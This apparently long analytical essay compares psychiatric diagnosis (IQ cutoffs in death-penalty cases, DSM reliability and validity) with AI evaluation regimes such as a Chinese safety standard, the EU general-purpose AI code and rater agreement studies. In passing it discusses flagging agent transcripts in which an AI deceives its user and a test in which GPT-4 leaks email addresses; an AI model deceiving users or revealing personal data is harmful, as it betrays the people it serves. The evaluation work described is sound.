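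Experts also disagree about whether test scores tend to be too low or too high. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, cited psychologists who trust a person's higher scores more, because anxiety, illness or lack of effort can lower a score. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities told the Court that when several scores are close together and far below 100, the true score is probably lower still. The composite calculation also produces a lower score, but it assumes Smith tried equally hard on every test.

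Even a perfect measure of IQ wouldn't be enough to diagnose intellectual disability. Clinicians also want to know whether a man can manage money and live on his own, which a score of 72 doesn't show.

### The case for a fixed line

The states had serious arguments. In the Idaho Office of the Attorney General's *Brief of Idaho, Arkansas, Florida, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska* (2025), lawyers for 18 states and the Arizona Legislature argued that the Court's test for cruel punishment, which refers to "evolving standards of decency", lets judges follow their own moral sense, so states can't predict which sentences will survive. They added that *Atkins* had promised to leave the details to the states. According to Law360's *High Court Mulls IQ Standards In Death Penalty Cases*, Alabama argued that the appeals court had made the IQ requirement meaningless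 by accepting the mere possibility of a score of 70.

Alito's dissent also argues that weighing everything would lead to unequal treatment. Cases would become contests between experts, and the trial court in Smith's case admitted that the outcome largely depended on which expert it believed. Two prisoners with identical scores could be treated differently because one had a more persuasive psychologist. *Atkins* had replaced case-by-case judgment with a general rule, and a vague definition of disability would reverse that change.

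Alito was also right to criticize any rule that relies on the lowest score, because it would favor prisoners simply for taking more tests. If the errors are independent, a prisoner with a true score of 73 who takes five tests has about a 59 percent chance of scoring 70 or below at least once.

But a bare line at 70 doesn't treat people equally either, since two prisoners with the same true score can land on opposite sides of it by luck. A state could partly avoid both problems by fixing the method as well as the line. A court might calculate a composite score and its error range, and hear evidence about daily life only if the range reaches 70. One of the methods Alito endorsed is similar. This approach would be predictable and would allow for error, although clinicians would still object that it excludes some people with severe daily difficulties.

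The psychological and psychiatric associations responded to a brief that called the DSM ideological by pointing out that they didn't design their criteria for death penalty cases. They wanted to show that nobody had bent the definition to save prisoners, but Alito cited their statement as a reason for courts to give IQ more weight than clinicians do.

### A pass mark in a Chinese standard

GB/T 45654-2025 labels its appendix of 31 risks "for reference", but the list is partly binding. Under the standard's assessment rules, using the list to label safety data is optional, but a service is non-compliant if fewer than 90 percent of its sampled answers are free of the listed risks, the pass mark set in section 5.2.

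The standard as a whole is formally voluntary, because the prefix GB/T marks a recommended national standard, while plain GB marks a mandatory one. Its practical force comes from China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The drafters wrote it partly to support that process, so a company that ignored it would need another way to satisfy officials. Its translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, think it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

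The 90 percent mark applies to all the risks combined, so a model can do badly on some if it does well on the rest. Appendix B, also "for reference", recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which cover core socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000, a risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5 percent of the total, so a model could fail every question about discrimination by age, gender, health and region and still score 90 percent if it answered everything else acceptably. A risk with 20 questions makes up 1 percent, so the model could instead fail every question on ten of those risks.

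Assessors don't have to use the whole bank, though. Section B.2.2.2 tells them to draw at least 1,000 questions at random for people to judge, and to make a similar draw for software to judge. It doesn't set a quota for any category. A model that would fail 200 of the 2,000 questions fails 100 of the 1,000 on average, which is also the most it can fail and still pass. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times \frac{1000}{1999}} \approx 6.7$$

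Such a model would pass a single draw about 53 percent of the time. It would pass both draws about 28 percent of the time, if the draws are independent and the software agrees with the human judges. A model that failed three categories of 50 questions would almost always pass, and one that failed five would almost never pass.

A separate refusal test closes part of this gap. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, drawn from a bank that covers the same 17 risks. The bank must have at least 500 questions, with at least 20 per risk, so a single risk can make up as little as 4 percent of the smallest bank. A model that answered every question on two such risks would almost certainly fail. But the bank need not cover the other 14 risks, which include defamation and invasion of privacy. Minimum numbers also protect less as a bank grows, since 50 questions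 are only half a percent of a bank of 10,000.

Section 5.2 repeats Florida's mistake of not allowing for measurement error. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time, and assessors test it on 1,000 questions from a very large bank. It would pass about one time in six, roughly as often as a person with a true IQ of 68 scores above 70. Retesting is easier with a model than with a person, who remembers earlier tests. Testers can reset the model and ask it another 10,000 questions, which would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help if the judges misread the answers.

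### A European code without a pass mark

The GPAI Code lists ten propensities but sets no score that a model must reach. Like the DSM, the Code gains force from a law that refers to it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on all providers of general-purpose models, and a company that doesn't sign the voluntary Code must show by other means that it meets those duties.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and providers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask how a company assessed a model's tendency toward "lawlessness"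 and whether the assessment was adequate, but it can't fine the company for scoring 89 percent on that tendency, since the Code has no such score.

The Code requires cut-offs, but each company chooses its own. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models haven't yet reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for errors, such as a test that fails to reveal everything a model can do. The Code's drafters included this allowance from the start, whereas Florida added one only after a court ruled against it. But two companies can still set different cut-offs and reach opposite decisions about the same behavior.

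Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) explain in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* how their private auditing company, Eticas, turns a named risk into a grade. Their example uses published test results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. Testers put email addresses into the model's context and checked whether it would reveal them. It never did when given no examples of such a leak, but it revealed the address in 51 percent of trials after one example and 84 percent after three.

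Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grades the model on the worst one, which here gives an E, the lowest grade. The Chinese standard pools its results, and a pooled figure for these three tests would be 45 percent. The cut-offs also depend on how the leak happens. The highest severity starts at 60 percent for information that a user typed in, but at 30 percent for personal data memorized during training, because the user doesn't know the model holds it.

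Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these thresholds a first version, and Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private. If a government office bought only systems graded C or better, it would be adopting by reference thresholds that the public could not read.

### Where cut-offs are likely to appear next

Cut-offs appeal most to officials who must decide many cases, can score them easily and need to show that they treat everyone alike. IQ met these conditions long before *Atkins*. Among the Code's propensities, hallucination comes closest to meeting them because testers can count false statements, while power-seeking has no agreed scale.

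If AI follows the same path, Europe's first official pass marks will apply to things that testers can count, such as leaked personal data, false statements or failures to refuse. They will probably come from documents used alongside the Code, such as purchasing rules or the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. By the end of 2028, at least one European public body or standards organization should have set a numerical pass mark of this kind for general-purpose models, but none will have set one for power-seeking or lawlessness.

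## Whether raters agree on the label

Under the Chinese standard, a service fails if assessors find a listed risk in more than a tenth of its sampled answers. A second team might object to different answers in the same sample, and then the result would depend partly on which team the company got. Psychiatrists have long measured this kind of disagreement with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.

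### Agreement by luck

Suppose two people read the same 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work and flag those in which the agent deceives its user. Each flags 50 transcripts, 20 of which the other also flags. They disagree about the remaining 30 on each list, or 60 transcripts in all, and agree about the other 940, so their raw agreement is 94 percent.

Two readers who each flagged 50 transcripts at random would do almost as well. Both would leave a transcript unflagged 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the time, and both would flag it 0.25 percent of the time, which makes 90.5 percent in all. Kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_c$:

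$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the readers did no better than chance. When both readers flag equally often, kappa also equals the difference between how often the second reader flags transcripts that the first flagged and how often the second flags those that the first didn't. Here the rates are 40 percent (20 out of 50) and 3.2 percent (30 out of 950), which again gives 0.37. The first reader's flag is therefore informative, but the second reader would still clear 30 of the 50 transcripts that the first one flagged.

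Raw agreement misleads most when the behavior is rare. If the second reader had flagged nothing, raw agreement would rise to 95 percent and kappa would fall to zero. If instead each reader had flagged half the transcripts and they still disagreed on 60, raw agreement would stay at 94 percent, but kappa would be 0.88.

The same thing happens with real patients. *Reliability of ADDIS for diagnoses of substance use disorders* reports on 30 people who each had the same diagnostic interview twice. The two interviews gave the same result for 93 percent of them on each of cannabis, alcohol and hallucinogens, but kappa was 0.87 for cannabis, 0.72 for alcohol and only 0.31 for hallucinogens. Twenty-eight of the 30 had no hallucinogen diagnosis either time, and the other two got a different result at each interview. Serious misbehavior by AI systems will often be about as rare, so a report that two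 raters "agreed 95 percent of the time" means little unless it also gives the number of cases they flagged.

### Two clinicians, two interviews

The APA tested drafts of DSM-5 at eleven academic centers in the United States and Canada. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013), the trials enrolled 2,246 patients, and two different clinicians interviewed over 86 percent of them. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, which kept the two judgments independent while leaving little time for patients to recover or fall ill. The 279 clinicians had about as much training in the new criteria as any clinician could get after publication. They interviewed patients in their usual way and then filled in a computer checklist of symptoms. The trials kept patients with several disorders in the sample.

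To estimate kappa precisely for a disorder that affects 5 percent of patients, a center would need about 28 cases, which would take a random sample of 560 patients. The organizers instead chose extra patients who seemed likely to have the disorders under study, then weighted the results to match each clinic's population. Researchers could use the same method to measure agreement on rare AI misbehavior.

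The trials produced usable estimates for 23 diagnoses. These are some of the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, pooled where more than one center tested the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mostly dementia) | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
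| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 |

Five of the 23 diagnoses scored 0.6 or higher, and nine scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Six scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and three scored below 0.2.

The figure for depression is worse than it may look. The adult centers diagnosed depression in about 30 percent of their patients. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means that a patient diagnosed with depression by one clinician has only a 50 percent chance of getting the same diagnosis from a second, compared with a 22 percent chance for a patient the first clinician did not diagnose with it.

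The criteria for major depression hadn't changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain this. The researchers attributed much of it to patients having several disorders. A veteran might have nightmares about combat, drink heavily and feel hopeless. One clinician might diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, alcohol use disorder and depression, while another decides that post-traumatic stress accounts for all of it. They agree on the first diagnosis but not on the other two, though they may have noticed the same symptoms. The results from Houston, where many of the patients came from a veterans' hospital, fit this pattern, with kappas of 0.69 for post-traumatic stress, 0.40 for alcohol use and 0.25 for depression. DSM-III had largely avoided the problem by ranking disorders, so that a diagnosis high in the order ruled out those below it. Later editions dropped many of these rules because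 following them meant losing useful information about patients.

The European Code's propensities overlap, so two evaluators who saw the same fraud could likewise record different numbers of them. A rule about whether to record every label that applies or only the main one would make them agree more often, even if neither changed their view of what the model did.

Agreement also varied widely between sites. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and for borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. The criteria were the same, so the differences must come from the patients, the clinicians or the way they worked. A single kappa for "bipolar disorder" therefore doesn't measure how reliably a particular clinic will diagnose it.

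### Why the DSM-III figures were higher

Agreement between clinicians had looked much better three decades earlier. *DSM-III field trials* (1979) reports an overall kappa for the main psychiatric disorders of 0.78 when two clinicians attended the same interview, and 0.66 when each interviewed the patient separately. In a joint interview, both clinicians hear the same answers. Psychiatric News, the APA's newspaper, points out that joint interviews therefore hide differences in how a patient comes across from one day to the next.

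Only the 0.66 figure can fairly be compared with the DSM-5 results, and only roughly. Both trials used ordinary clinical interviews and tried to find typical patients. But many diagnoses in the DSM-III trials had fewer than six patients, so the researchers combined them into broad classes such as anxiety disorders. Two clinicians who disagreed about whether a patient had panic disorder or generalized anxiety disorder would therefore count as agreeing. The DSM-III researchers also gave no margins of error.

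The DSM-IV trials are even harder to compare. They mostly used selected patients in specialist clinics and scripted research interviews, and when the researchers measured reliability at all, they often had two clinicians watch the same videotape. Kirk adds in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* that the APA approved DSM-IV in 1993 before anyone had published results from its reliability studies.

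An interview script does seem to help raters agree. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 46 studies in which people went through a standardized interview twice. The pooled kappa was 0.69, though results varied widely across studies. According to the study's summary in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, agreement was better for substance use disorders than for mental disorders, so the kappa for conditions like depression must be lower. Part of the disagreement in ordinary practice probably arises before anyone applies the criteria, because clinicians ask different questions.

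### How much agreement is enough

In January 2012, before the results of the DSM-5 trials came out, the trials' chief methodologist, Helena Kraemer, and four colleagues published the standards they planned to judge them by. Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* lists these standards. A kappa above 0.8 would "be almost miraculous", and one between 0.6 and 0.8 would be "cause for celebration". A kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal, and one between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. Kraemer and her colleagues argued that psychiatry shouldn't have to do better than the rest of medicine. When doctors separately examined the same children for skin infections, for example, kappa was only about 0.4.

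Robert Spitzer, who had led DSM-III, objected that his own trial had reached 0.66 with separate interviews, so ordinary clinicians could evidently do better than the new standards required. He and his coauthors also noted that the skin researchers had called their own agreement poor. In a January 2012 piece collected in Dx Revision Watch's *The Trouble with Timelines*, Allen Frances, who had led DSM-IV, compared agreement between 0.2 and 0.4 to that of two monkeys throwing darts at a board of diagnoses. A response in Psychiatric Times called the new standard "a drastic lowering of the bar".

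Kraemer's group replied that the old trials had made the manual look more reliable than it was. In the DSM-III trials, they said, clinicians had chosen which patients to assess, and the organizers had trusted them to make their diagnoses independently. (*Part II* describes the DSM-III sample as random, which is hard to reconcile with clinicians choosing the patients.) Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases. Four kappas were 1.00, each based on three patients or fewer. Kraemer's group also said that they had meant the range from 0.2 to 0.4 mainly for rare disorders, where a little random error can obscure the signal. If 5 percent of patients have a disorder and kappa is 0.2, a patient who gets the diagnosis once has a 24 percent chance of getting it again, compared with 4 percent for a patient who did not get it the first time.

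The reply explains well why nobody should treat 0.66 as a record that DSM-5 failed to match. It does much less to explain the result for depression, one of the most common diagnoses in the trials. The official description of the low scores also became more favorable. *Part II* labels kappas between 0.2 and 0.39 "questionable", but in Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, Kraemer and the task force's chair, David Kupfer, call the six diagnoses in that range "acceptable but low". The APA revised or withdrew the three diagnoses with the worst scores. It kept major depression, which would be hard to leave out of the manual.

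How much agreement is enough depends on how the label will be used. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* estimates that about a third of patients in a general psychiatric practice may not get a reliable diagnosis from a single interview. A psychiatrist can see the patient again, hear from the family and change the diagnosis. A regulator who fines a company based on one assessment has less room to correct a mistake, so a kappa that is tolerable in a clinic may be too low to justify a penalty.

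### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Developers collect many human judgments about AI answers but seldom report how much the judges agree. The people who checked the labels in *Values in the Wild* could already see what the model had chosen, so we can't calculate a kappa from their answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major papers on training models with human feedback, which found that most give no agreement statistics in their methods.

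Their own study looked at mental health, where a bad answer can be dangerous. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or eating disorders, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists rated each answer on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of each score, and they practiced together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session. They didn't know which model had written which answer.

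Jafari and colleagues mainly used the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead of kappa because the raters gave scores, not yes-or-no labels. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. ICCs for the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the pooled ICC was 0.269.

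All three psychiatrists had read the same text, which made this the easier kind of test, like DSM-III's joint interviews, but their agreement was still poor. One reason may be that the answers were similar in quality, as answers from well-trained chatbots may well be. The ICC falls when answers vary little in quality, just as kappa falls when a behavior is rare.

But much of the disagreement was one-sided, which the similarity of the answers can't explain. The lowest ICC was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which measured how clearly the answer showed the limits of what an AI can do. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. Of the 170 answers that A scored as 4, C scored 163 as 2. In an interview afterwards, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it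 was enough that the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold different clinical philosophies, and that no rubric or larger panel will make them agree. That seems too strong for the boundaries scale. A committee could decide whether a good answer must include an explicit reminder, and C and A could both apply the rule, whatever they thought of it. DSM-III similarly got psychoanalysts and biologists to use the same checklist. Such a rule settles how to score an answer, but it might still be the wrong rule.

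The researchers are on firmer ground when they warn against averaging. If one rater has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.269$ and three raters, this gives 0.525, which matches their pooled figure for averaged scores. Reaching 0.80 would take eleven psychiatrists, or 42 for the boundaries scale alone. An average over that many raters would be stable, but on the boundaries scale it would blend two standards, and a model trained on it would be trained toward a score that neither A nor C thought right.

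The study also claims that raters disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. The average deviation between raters was significantly higher, statistically, for suicidal thoughts (0.598 points) than for ADHD (0.461), but the same table gives a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. With only three raters, the study can show that trained experts sometimes disagree this badly, but not how often. Disagreement also varied with the model under review. On boundaries, it was greatest for GPT-5, so an agreement figure from one company's chatbot may not hold for another's, just as a kappa from the Mayo Clinic doesn't hold for San Antonio.

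### When disagreement cancels out

AI evaluation can sometimes set a lower pass mark for rater agreement than medicine can. A psychiatrist diagnoses one patient at a time, so every disagreement affects somebody. An evaluator usually wants to know how often a model misbehaves across many answers, and random disagreements then tend to cancel. The two readers of the 1,000 transcripts mostly flagged different ones as deceptive, but both would report that the agent was deceptive 5 percent of the time. A regulator who needed only that rate could accept a kappa of 0.37.

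When one rater consistently scores lower than another, the differences don't average out over many answers. Suppose a regulator required 90 percent of answers to score at least 3 on boundaries. All 360 answers would pass if Rater A assessed them, but at least 92 percent would fail if Rater C did. For a pass mark, the most useful figure to publish alongside kappa is therefore how often each rater gives a failing score.

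### Whether a checklist ensures agreement

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong claims that the structure of the DSM-style criteria ensures two clinicians independently examining the same data on a model would reach the same diagnosis, but reports no test of this. The paper applies the criteria in a single case report, and Jeong acknowledges that nobody has checked whether raters agree on its separate scheme for describing a model's temperament.

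Results from psychiatry give little reason to expect so much agreement from a checklist. Depression has had explicit criteria since 1980, but its kappa in the DSM-5 trials was 0.28. In the DSM-III trials, kappa was 0.78 even when two clinicians sat in on the same interview, which is closer to Jeong's scenario of two people with the same data.

Long checklists can also compound small errors. Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome requires four features. Suppose a model has all four, and each of two raters spots each feature 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, each rater makes the diagnosis with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and the two agree only $0.66^2 + 0.34^2 \approx 55$ percent of the time. They could do better if the criteria specified how inconsistent a model's reasoning has to be, or how large a drop in performance counts.

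In the founding case, Jeong withdrew the diagnosis of Mistral 7B even though the data were the same and only the rule about stress tests had changed. Another rater who hadn't heard of the change would have kept the first diagnosis.

Still, AI researchers can improve a checklist much faster than psychiatrists can. The researchers can give the same transcripts to fifty raters, find the criterion that causes the most disagreement, rewrite it and test it again the following week. The DSM-5 trials took most of a year, and the patients couldn't repeat their interviews word for word.

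### A judge that agrees with itself

Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a language model assign the labels, as Huang and colleagues did with Claude. With its randomness switched off, a model given the same transcript and instructions will assign the same label nearly every time. Its kappa with itself will therefore be close to 1, which is higher than a psychiatrist could achieve.

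But this only shows that one rater is consistent. Rater C was consistent too, giving 92 percent of answers a 2 for boundaries, but that didn't make C agree with A. Psychiatric researchers care more about whether another clinician would give a patient the same diagnosis, because patients change clinics. The equivalent test for an AI label is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the company that built the judge or the wording of its instructions, and see whether the labels stay the same. A developer who reports only that its judge gave identical labels on a second run hasn't shown that they would.

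Adding a second model as judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kappa corrects for the agreement that independent guessing would produce, but not for errors that both judges share. If two models both flagged every transcript in which the agent wrote the word "secretly", and no others, they would have a perfect kappa and would miss every lie the agent told without using the word. Models that learned from similar text, or from each other's answers, may well share such errors. Human labels are the obvious check, but when people disagree among themselves, a model can't agree closely with all of them, and a judge that matched Rater A on boundaries would almost always contradict Rater C.

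The best test would copy the DSM-5 design. Two teams would write their own prompts and try them on the same 50 or more models. For each of the European Code's propensities, each team would sort the models into a better half and a worse half, so that a propensity's rarity doesn't distort kappa. If someone runs such a study by the end of 2028, kappa should be above 0.6 for hallucination, where the teams can check statements against facts, and below 0.4 for misalignment with human values. For deception, kappa should be at least 0.1 higher when both teams label one shared set of transcripts than when each team collects its own.

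## Whether the categories correspond to anything

A high kappa for "deception" or "power-seeking" would show that raters agree on when to apply the label, but not that the label names a single thing. Doctors can agree on which patients have a fever even when those patients have different diseases. Psychiatrists have had to look for other kinds of evidence that a diagnosis corresponds to a single disorder.

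### How psychiatrists test a diagnosis

Robins and Guze demonstrated their tests of validity on schizophrenia in 1970. Doctors had long known that some patients with this diagnosis recovered, and many assumed those patients had a mild form of the illness. Robins and Guze reviewed studies that followed patients for years and studies of their families. Doctors could predict fairly well who would recover, and the relatives of those patients had more mood disorders than the relatives of other patients. Robins and Guze concluded that the patients who recovered had a different illness.

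A category that fails a test can still be useful, because researchers can learn from the failure where to redraw it. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* describes this as a feedback process. It also notes that only two of the five "phases", describing the disorder and separating it from others, are steps in a method. The other three, laboratory, follow-up and family studies, are sources of evidence that researchers can use at any point.

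DSM-III's drafters expected that once clinicians could agree on a diagnosis, later research would show that it was valid. For most diagnoses that hasn't happened. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* calls the failure to meet Robins and Guze's standards for validity "the great shock of the past forty years". *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* compares each standard with what psychiatrists knew by 2009. Laboratory abnormalities weren't specific to any one disorder, different disorders ran in the same families, and a patient's diagnosis could change over the years from brief depression to major depression and then to bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

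The tests may be too strict, though, since they assume that each disorder is a separate disease. High blood pressure would also fail some of them, because it has no natural border with normal blood pressure and often occurs with diabetes and obesity. Yet treating it prevents strokes.

### 227 ways to be depressed

DSM-5 lists nine symptoms of major depression. A patient needs at least five, and at least one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The number of ways to have five or more of nine symptoms is

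$$\binom{9}{5}+\binom{9}{6}+\binom{9}{7}+\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9}=126+84+36+9+1=256$$

Some of these combinations don't count because they include neither low mood nor loss of interest. Their symptoms all come from the other seven, which is possible in 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 ways, leaving 227 combinations that qualify.

Two patients can have major depression without sharing low mood. Suppose one woman feels low and worthless, can't concentrate, thinks about death and lies awake. Another has lost interest in everything, has no appetite, moves slowly, feels exhausted and sleeps twelve hours a day. Both meet the criteria for major depression, but the only criterion they share is disturbed sleep, which affects them in opposite ways.

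If opposites like these are counted separately, along with the other variants within each symptom, there are 16,400 possible combinations, according to *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*. Many occur in practice. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* reports 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients in an American treatment study, or fewer than four patients per profile on average.

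Post-traumatic stress disorder allows even more variety. A patient needs at least one of five symptoms of reliving the event, one of two kinds of avoidance, two of seven changes in mood and thinking, and two of six signs of being on edge. That makes 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120 combinations.

Such totals alone don't show that the categories are arbitrary, though critics often use them to argue this. A longer checklist automatically allows more combinations, and even a single influenza virus can cause almost any combination of fever, cough, headache and aching muscles. A diagnosis that allows more combinations isn't necessarily less reliable either. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians agreed much better about post-traumatic stress than about depression, even though the criteria for post-traumatic stress allow nearly 3,000 times as many combinations.

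The important question is whether different combinations of symptoms have different causes or need different treatments. This is hard to find out, partly because researchers don't all study the same kinds of patients. *Reviewing the genetics of heterogeneity in depression* counts more than 280 rating scales for depression, and the common ones overlap only moderately in the symptoms they cover. Two teams looking for genes linked to "depression" may therefore have studied partly different conditions.

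### Several labels for one patient

About 45 percent of people with a psychiatric diagnosis also meet the criteria for another, according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*. Having two illnesses is common in the rest of medicine too, but some of the overlap in psychiatry arises because the diagnostic checklists share symptoms. Generalized anxiety disorder requires lasting, excessive worry and three of six other symptoms. Those six include fatigue, poor concentration and disturbed sleep, which are also symptoms of depression. A depressed patient with all three meets the main criteria for both disorders if they also have lasting, excessive worry.

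The border between illness and health is no clearer. *Boundaries of Major Depression* (1998) used data on twins to test whether the DSM's threshold of five symptoms marked a real border. If it did, people just above the threshold should have had a much higher risk of later depression than people just below it, and so should their twins. Instead, most of the risks rose gradually. The study concluded that depression might be a convention imposed on a continuum.

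### The break of 2013

A convention does little harm while people remember that it is one. In a 2010 essay, Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), argued that psychiatrists had forgotten this and were treating categories agreed for convenience as if they were discovered things, a mistake he called reification. Grant reviewers, journals and drug regulators expected researchers to select patients by DSM diagnosis. A study of sleep loss in depression would then leave out anxious patients with the same sleep loss, so researchers couldn't learn from it what the two groups had in common. Selecting patients by diagnosis therefore limited the evidence that might have corrected the categories.

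In April 2013, less than three weeks before DSM-5 came out, NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. He said the manual's weakness was its lack of validity, and compared its method to diagnosing people by the nature of their chest pain. Two weeks later, though, Insel and the APA's president-elect said in a joint statement that the DSM and the ICD remained the best information available for diagnosing patients.

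NIMH's alternative for research was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which it had begun developing in 2009. Under RDoC, a researcher might study everyone who comes to a clinic and measure how each responds to threat or reward, instead of comparing people who have schizophrenia with people who don't. The measurements can range from genes and brain circuits to behavior and patients' self-reports. In 2016, for example, Brett Clementz and colleagues used brain and cognitive tests to sort people with psychosis into three groups. Each group included people diagnosed with schizophrenia and people diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

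Abandoning a weak classification doesn't by itself produce a stronger one. RDoC has produced a large body of research but no replacement for the manual. In 2017 Insel said the institute had spent about $20 billion during his 13 years there without, in his view, reducing suicides or hospital stays. That sum paid for far more than RDoC, though, and basic research can take decades to help patients.

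The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), published in 2017, groups symptoms that tend to occur together. Its developers used statistics to find these groups, then arranged them into increasingly broad dimensions. A patient gets separate scores for dimensions such as distress and detachment from other people. The developers have since produced a questionnaire of about 400 items, which some clinics have tried.

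Scores have advantages over yes-or-no labels. In a 2011 review of 58 studies, Kristian Markon and colleagues found that continuous measures of mental illness were about 15 percent more reliable and 37 percent more valid than categories. In the DSM-5 trials, adults who rated their own symptoms on five-point scales mostly gave similar answers at two visits, although their clinicians, who had the harder task of agreeing with each other, often disagreed about the diagnosis. But symptoms can occur together without a shared cause. Sleeplessness makes people tired, so the two would go together even if no single disorder caused both.

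Defenders of categories argue that a diagnosis can be useful without being valid. Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky made this case in 2003. They thought few diagnoses had been shown to have natural boundaries, but many helped doctors predict how a patient would fare and which treatment might work. For example, a psychiatrist who diagnoses mania knows to consider lithium, whether or not mania is a single disease.

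Doctors also have to decide whether to treat someone, and they can't decide that from a score unless somebody sets a cutoff. IQ is a dimension too, and courts have argued for more than twenty years about the cutoff of 70.

### Four axes for 339 values

HiTOP's developers looked for patterns among symptoms, and researchers at Anthropic have done much the same with the values Claude expresses. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, started from the 3,307 labels that Huang and colleagues had collected. The researchers grouped labels with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, drawing equally on three models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

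The researchers then looked for a few axes that summarized which values Claude tended to express together. They allowed for differences in the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed. They settled on four axes:

- deference or caution
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor or execution, meaning frankness about uncertainty or a polished, confident result

Together, the four axes capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. If the 339 values were unrelated and all varied equally, any four axes would capture only about 1.2 percent (4/339), so the values do form patterns. But two conversations could score the same on all four axes and still differ in most of the values Claude expressed. A regulator who replaced the full list with four scores would lose the other 85 percent of the variation.

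Some of the other 85 percent must be labeling error, because Claude made about 105 million yes-or-no judgments and no axis can capture random mistakes. Labeling the same conversations again would show how much of the variation is noise and how much is real but missed by the axes.

A higher percentage wouldn't show that the axes describe Claude's character. A rater who marks "warmth" in a conversation will probably also mark "positivity" and "encouragement", because the words mean nearly the same thing. The warmth axis might therefore partly describe how the rater uses language. Repeating the analysis with a rater from another company would be a good test of this. The axes also share some of their main values, just as depression and anxiety share symptoms. "Transparency", for example, contributes strongly to both rigor and candor.

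Anthropic points out that the results match people's impressions of the models. Users had complained that Claude Opus 4.7 hedged its answers, and the results showed it leaning toward caution. The company had described Claude Sonnet 4.6 as warm, and the results showed it leaning toward warmth. This is some evidence that the method works, but the impressions came from reading similar conversations. Similarly, when two doctors describe a patient the same way, their agreement doesn't show what will happen to the patient later.

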